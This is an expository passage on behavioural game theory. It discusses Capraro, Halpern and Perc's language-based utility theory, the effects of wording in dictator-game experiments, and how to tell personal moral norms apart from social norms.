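Capraro, Halpern and Perc propose a more general approach, in which people have preferences over descriptions as well as outcomes. The theory starts with a language, a set of sentences about whatever matters to the player. A situation is a complete and consistent list of which sentences are true, and the player assigns a utility to each situation. If the language can only describe which action each player chose, the result is ordinary game theory. If it can also describe an action as stealing, two situations with the same payoffs can have different utilities.

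The sentences can also describe beliefs. In one example, Bob wants to propose to Alice, but only if it will surprise her. Proposing is worth 1 to him if she doesn't expect it and 0 if she does. Guilt aversion fits into the theory in the same way, because a sentence can state what the other person expects.

The theory makes distinctive predictions when the language is coarser than reality. A shopper who thinks of prices only as "under $60" or "$60 and over" will treat $59.98 and $59.99 alike but react to the extra cent that makes the price $60. In games, this suggests that swapping one word for another should have little effect if both words put the action in the same category, and a large effect if they don't. Capraro and Vanzo's results roughly fit this pattern, since "steal" affected play differently from the other words.

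Without further assumptions, though, the theory restates framing effects more than it explains them. Inferring a description's utility from how people play is as circular as inferring a norm that way. To make predictions, the theory needs a way to work out a description's utility before anyone plays.

Capraro, Halpern and Perc suggest using sentiment analysis, in which software scores how positive or negative a text is. People might avoid actions with negative descriptions and favour those with positive ones. We can roughly check this idea with Capraro and Vanzo's six words, which they chose from a database of such scores. Capraro, Vanzo and Cabrales report in *Playing with words* that the database scores "steal" and "demand" as negative, "take" and "give" as neutral, and "donate" and "boost" as positive.

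A negative name for the selfish action should make people more generous than a neutral one, and so should a positive name for the unselfish action. This holds for "steal", but "demand" had about the same effect as "take", and the positive word "boost" produced the fewest unselfish choices. People's moral ratings predicted choices much better. People apparently think well of boosting someone without thinking it very wrong not to, and a score for the word alone doesn't capture this. Six words are too few to reject the idea, but they suggest that the theory still depends on asking people for their moral judgements. Capraro, Halpern and Perc also say they know of no study measuring how much behaviour language-based models explain.

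### When the two norms agree

Personal and social norms are easiest to tell apart when they conflict. Capraro, Halpern and Perc give the example of a vegan who can buy a steak for $5 or a vegan meal for $10. The vegan knows that most people approve of eating meat but buys the vegan meal anyway, so in this case the personal norm is stronger.

In most economic games, people's own views are close to what they think others approve of. Suppose the two ratings in Bašić and Verrina's formula are identical for every action. Then

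γS(a) + δP(a) = (γ + δ)S(a)

and choices reveal only the sum of the two weights. If a new description lowers both ratings of an action by 0.2, its utility falls by 0.4 for a person with γ = 2 and δ = 0, who cares only about others' approval. It also falls by 0.4 for a person with γ = 0 and δ = 2, who cares only about personal morals. The two people will behave identically under every description.

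Frames probably tend to change both ratings at once. In *Playing with words*, Capraro, Vanzo and Cabrales let 332 recipients choose which of the six wordings a dictator would read. The recipients chose "steal" more often than expected by chance. In a follow-up study, those who chose "steal" were more likely than those who chose "boost" to expect the larger payoff. People therefore seem to dislike stealing themselves and to know that others dislike it too.

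The evidence supports a role for personal morals, but it doesn't show that they matter more than others' approval when wording changes behaviour. To test that, researchers could ask people to rate each action under two descriptions, once by their own standards and once by society's, and have the same people play both versions some weeks later. Personal morals would be the better explanation if people who changed only their personal ratings between descriptions played the two versions differently, while people who changed only their societal ratings did not. None of the experiments described here did this.
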